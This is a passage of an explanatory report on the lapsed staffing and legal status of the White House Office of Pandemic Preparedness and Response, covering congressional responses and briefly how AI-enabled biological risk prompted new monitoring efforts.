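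They objected to how few people the office had. A former White House official told NOTUS that nobody could run it "as an army of one". Cohen said the two officials deserved a full staff, and another source expected them to be "very selective" about what they took on. One person can convene calls and settle a dispute between agencies during an outbreak, but would find it much harder to also review every department's plans, run drills and track vaccine supplies, because emergencies always take priority over that slower work.

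All five former health officials who spoke to NOTUS thought limited staffing left the country at risk of being underprepared. Friedrichs told the Washington Post that the cuts "unquestionably" had that effect. These judgments are informed, but most come from people who used to do the work, and nobody has measured the effect.

### How AI entered the matter

The White House had up to 30 biosecurity specialists under Biden, but most were gone by the time AI made their work more urgent. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI concluded that its models were close to a level of biological skill that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. It briefed the administration and hosted more than 50 government experts at a meeting on biological defense that July.

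The administration was then focused on removing barriers to AI development and had already revoked a 2023 Biden order that called for stronger biological safeguards. Its attitude began to change in the spring of 2026, when new models proved able to break into computer networks. Officials who had seen that danger took more interest in AI's biological risks. OpenAI held a series of briefings on those risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to a person familiar with them.

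The Post's report described a White House working to strengthen its defenses against biological attack. What had changed by late summer was spread across several offices:

| Where | What was new | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPPR | Brenner, on detail from HHS | Several outbreaks at once, according to the White House |
| NSC | Idowu, as director of bioresponse | Ebola, in former officials' view |
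| OSTP | A planned group of agencies to monitor AI in biology | AI |
| White House cybersecurity office, with a senior HHS official | A new initiative, which Politico reported in August | AI |

The OSTP group comes from the July policy on high-risk research. That policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The Pentagon was also using AI to develop new defenses faster, for instance by analyzing billions of changes to antibodies.

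The White House is known to have added two officials, both because of outbreaks. Fear of AI led to briefings, a monitoring group and an initiative, but no published account shows that it led the White House to rebuild anything like the earlier team. The White House disputes that it was slow, saying that it had been "developing policy for over a year", including in its 2025 AI Action Plan. One of the former experts thought the administration could not make policy with "staying power" without specialist staff, and the long wait for rules on genetic material lends some support to that criticism.

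Federal spending did not suggest a rebuilding either. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. In September, the Atlantic Council article still described White House capacity as something Trump needed to restore.

### Brenner's move to the FDA

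On 30 November 2026 the administration named Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA, two weeks after Trump withdrew his nominee for the permanent job. Acting agency heads can typically serve for 210 days, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026), an Associated Press story. The story also reports that Trump was increasingly unlikely to get a permanent commissioner confirmed, with Democrats due to take control of the Senate in January.

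The Associated Press and CIDRAP both describe Brenner's career without mentioning OPPR, and no one has publicly reported a replacement for her there. The post may not be vacant, because the White House has not announced the end of her detail and she could be holding both jobs for a time.

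## Was the administration following the law, and how did Congress respond?

Between January 2025 and June 2026 the administration was probably not complying with section 2104, because the section requires a director and Trump had not appointed one. The lack of staff is weaker evidence of a violation, since the section sets no minimum. Brenner's arrival in July 2026 solved the problem only if Trump formally appointed her, and the White House has not said whether he did. No court is known to have ruled on the section, so these judgments rest on its wording. Congress could have pressed the White House over the office but did very little.

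### January to June 2025: some staff, no director

Under Section 2104, the office "shall be headed by a Director" whom the president appoints, but nobody held that post after 20 January 2025. The section sets no deadline and every new president needs time to fill jobs, so a vacancy of a few weeks would have been easy to defend. After many months it was much harder to defend, because Trump could have filled the post without Senate confirmation and already had a qualified candidate, Parker, on the NSC staff.

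The vacancy also held up other duties. Only a director can hire or borrow staff, so the six people Trump inherited could not replace colleagues who left. There was also no director to lead the interdepartmental working group. Agencies still met about bird flu, but the section describes a broader review of preparedness.

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets another official fill many senior posts for a limited time, but it covers only posts that need Senate confirmation. The OPPR director's post does not, so the act neither provided for an acting director nor set a deadline for finding a permanent one.

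### July 2025 to June 2026: an empty office

The office continued to exist in law after its last employee left. A copy of the U.S. Code current through Public Law 119-102, from the Congress elected in 2024, still contains the section on the office. Having no employees does not clearly break the law, since staffing is optional.

The director's report to the president and two committees of Congress, required every two years, is the clearest example of a duty that came due when nobody was in place to perform it. It was due on 29 June 2026, a few days before Brenner started work. No such report is publicly known, but the section of the law that mandates it doesn't require the White House to publish it, so only the committees can say for certain whether they received one.

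The duty to appoint an industry liaison is less clear. The liaison must be appointed within 10 days of the start of a federal response to a biological threat that "may pose a risk to national security", and must have a plan for communicating with the affected industries by day 20. The CDC restricted entry to the United States over Ebola on 18 May 2026. If that began such a response, the liaison should have been in place by 28 May. But the U.S. Code does not define when a response begins or who decides whether a threat is serious enough, so the White House could argue that the 10-day period never began.

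### From July 2026: one official on detail

The White House told NOTUS about Brenner's detail but did not say that Trump had appointed her director. An official on detail normally keeps her permanent job and salary at her home agency. Section 2104 sets the director's pay at the second-highest level for senior federal officials and contains no provision for filling the position with an official on detail.

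Trump may have appointed Brenner director while HHS kept paying her, and nothing in the section clearly rules that out. Or HHS may have only lent her to the White House, in which case she led the office but it had no director. The difference matters because only a director has the section's staffing powers and the seat on the National Security Council.

If Brenner was the director, the administration met the requirement for a head of the office from July until at least 30 November, even though she had no staff. She would also have inherited the overdue report. Her move to the FDA has reopened the question of whether the administration meets the requirement. The 210-day limit that ABC News reports for acting agency heads applies to her new job but not her old one, so the White House has no deadline for replacing her at OPPR.

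### Can three councils do the office's job?

Critics say the administration had to keep the office itself, even if its work was done elsewhere. The former OPPR leader who wrote in Think Global Health accused the administration, in the author's own wording, of failing to "fulfill its legal obligation to maintain the office". The accusation is strongest about the director's post, because the section requires no particular staff or budget.

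James Lawler, a physician and a director at the University of Nebraska's Global Center for Health Security, told Laub in an interview that Congress had directed that the office should exist, and that the Constitution requires the president to carry out the laws Congress passes. Lawler is not a lawyer, and he believed that Parker had led the office. He also criticized Democrats, accusing the Biden administration of deciding, for political reasons, that it was "done with pandemics".

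Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, gave Goodman a similar opinion in March 2025. If Congress has set up an agency, he said, the president "can't dismantle it or transform it into another".

The White House responded in July 2026 that the National Security, Homeland Security and Domestic Policy Councils were handling the work together to cover both global and domestic needs. It gave no legal justification, but its statement suggests the argument that Congress wanted someone in the White House to coordinate the work and that it should not matter which staff does so.

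Parts of section 2104 support that view. The director's "primary function" is to advise and to support coordination, and presidents can take advice from anyone. The director must also avoid unnecessarily duplicating other offices' work. The president's lawyers might also argue that Congress cannot dictate whom he consults on his own staff, although the White House is not known to have made that argument about OPPR.

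The rest of the section, however, suggests that Congress did not intend the councils to replace the director. It makes the director a member of both the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council, so Congress evidently expected the director to work alongside two of the three councils. The industry liaison must work within OPPR, and an OPPR representative must chair the working group. The councils can coordinate agencies but cannot perform duties that Congress assigned to a particular official.

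The history of the law also weakens the White House's case. In 2020 six senators asked Trump to restore the pandemic unit he had closed two years earlier. The White House replied that it had not dismantled the unit but had absorbed it into another division with similar responsibilities, according to The Public's Radio. That answer was legally reasonable then, because no statute protected the unit. Section 2104 would achieve little if a president could absorb the new office in the same way.

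A 2013 ruling offers some guidance. The federal appeals court in Washington ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to resume work on a license for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site. The court wrote that a president must carry out what a statute requires as long as Congress has provided money for it and the president has no constitutional objection.

Friedrichs told Goodman that performing all of OPPR's functions would cost about $6.8 million a year. Congress added money to the budget of the Executive Office of the President but did not reserve any for OPPR. The lack of reserved funding is a fair excuse for a small staff but a poor one for having no director, because the White House could probably have found the money for one salary.

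### Who could enforce the law?

Congress has the most direct power. It could provide money that only OPPR can spend, or withhold other White House funds until the president appoints a director. It can also hold hearings, but OPPR has no one to testify while it is empty. Senators cannot use a confirmation hearing to get promises about the office, because the director does not require Senate confirmation.

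The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can investigate when Congress asks and can publish legal opinions. It also decides whether the executive branch is unlawfully withholding money Congress appropriated, and can sue to have the money released. That power is of little use here because Congress never set money aside for OPPR. GAO is not known to have ruled on whether the White House is complying with section 2104.

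Anyone who sued would first have to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy. Everyone shares the risk of a less prepared country, and no individual could easily prove that a director would have reduced it. Members of Congress would also have trouble. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that six members lacked standing to challenge a law that weakened their power over spending, because their injury was too abstract. A drug company might have a better chance if it argued that it had lost the industry liaison required by section 2104, but it would still have to show how that loss had harmed it.

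Even a plaintiff with standing might not get a court order requiring the appointment of an OPPR director. Only the president can make that appointment. Most lawsuits over neglected government duties rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that this act does not cover the president's own actions. There is no known lawsuit over the vacancy.

### American Oversight's records requests

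A request for records avoids the problem of standing, because a person can sue if an agency refuses to release them. On 16 July 2026 American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that had sued for records of the first Trump administration's COVID-19 response, sent requests to OPPR and HHS under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for:

- the government's preparedness plans and response playbook
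- records of the meetings and briefings that OPPR had convened
- Brenner's messages about emerging diseases
- ethics and personnel records on her appointment
- her communications with the White House while she was Kennedy's senior counselor

The personnel records matter most to the legal dispute because they would probably show whether Trump appointed Brenner director or HHS merely lent her. The playbook request could settle whether the administration replaced the Biden-era plans after setting them aside. No result from the requests is publicly known.

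The request to OPPR could itself lead to a legal fight. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House units that only advise and assist the president. Goodman reported that OPPR was subject to records requests, but if the White House disputes this, a judge will have to decide whether the office has enough authority of its own to count as an agency.

### What Congress did

Few known actions in Congress concerned OPPR itself. In the most direct, Murray told Goodman in March 2025 that Trump "cannot legally disband OPPR" and that it was "deeply concerning" that he had moved it into the NSC, but she did not say that the move was illegal. Murray had met regularly with Friedrichs when he was director to discuss bird flu and other outbreaks, and those meetings ended with the vacancy.

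Fifteen months later, Murray and 16 colleagues, all Democrats except the independent Angus King, wrote to Kennedy about other empty posts. In the *Letter to Secretary Kennedy on Public Health Leadership Vacancies* (2026), from Senator Murray's office, they objected to the lack of permanent leaders at the CDC, the FDA and ASPR, and called for a "fully coordinated" national strategy to replace "an ad-hoc response". OPPR is responsible for that kind of coordination, but the letter never mentions the office. One likely reason is that Kennedy runs HHS and has no authority over OPPR. The senators asked him to list every vacant leadership post in his department, so a complete answer would not have covered OPPR.

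Other Democrats also focused on the wider cuts. In May 2026, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called on the administration to rehire outbreak workers, restore money for the CDC and HHS, and rejoin the World Health Organization's warning network (Armour, 2026, *Amid Ebola, Hantavirus Outbreaks, Democrats Decry Trump's Health Cuts*). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, did raise OPPR, urging members of Congress to ask Secretary of State Marco Rubio who was in charge of the Ebola response, given that the office was "not operational". It is unclear whether any member did so.

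Republicans had helped create OPPR, but their known statements on preparedness in 2026 were about other bodies. At a hearing on 15 July for the nominees to lead the CDC and ASPR, Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, stressed the importance of preparing for emergencies. The senators asked mostly about vaccines and research, according to FABBS's *HELP Committee Hears From Nominated CDC and HHS Leadership* (2026), a summary from a federation of behavioral science associations. Roll Call (2026) found in May that how concerned members of Congress were about the country's ability to respond to outbreaks often depended on their party, according to KFF Health News' *Morning Briefing* (2026).

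Congress's final spending agreement for fiscal 2026 also had no line for OPPR, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2026*. It provided $20 million for the National Cyber Director and about $21.8 million for the drug policy office, both of which Congress created by statute. It also kept the joint budget of the National Security and Homeland Security Councils at $19 million. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-236* had recommended cutting that budget to $12.5 million, below the $16.8 million that the White House requested. The House's version of the explanatory statement is in the Congressional Record as *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Cole* (14 January 2026).

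The White House could still have paid for a director from its general budget. But the agreement funded two of the three councils that the White House says are doing the pandemic work, and reserved nothing for OPPR, which Congress created to lead that work. Both parties share responsibility for this, because Congress had not funded OPPR under Biden either.

Congress also had not finished renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, the main law behind ASPR's programs. Many of its provisions were due to expire in September 2023, and Congress extended several of them temporarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). An undated JBizNews opinion article, *Congress must reauthorize the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, still called for renewal after Trump nominated a new head of ASPR. OPPR does not depend on that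 law, since section 2104 has no expiry date, but a renewal bill would be a convenient place to add what the section lacks, such as a deadline for appointing a director.

Once Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to call hearings on OPPR and demand the report that was due in June 2026. They could also propose money for the office, but the House would have to agree and Trump sign the bill. OPPR will have to compete with other health priorities, even among the people who once ran it. In November, its former deputy director, Romanik, urged the new Congress to write the CDC's scientific independence into law (*Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics*, 2026).
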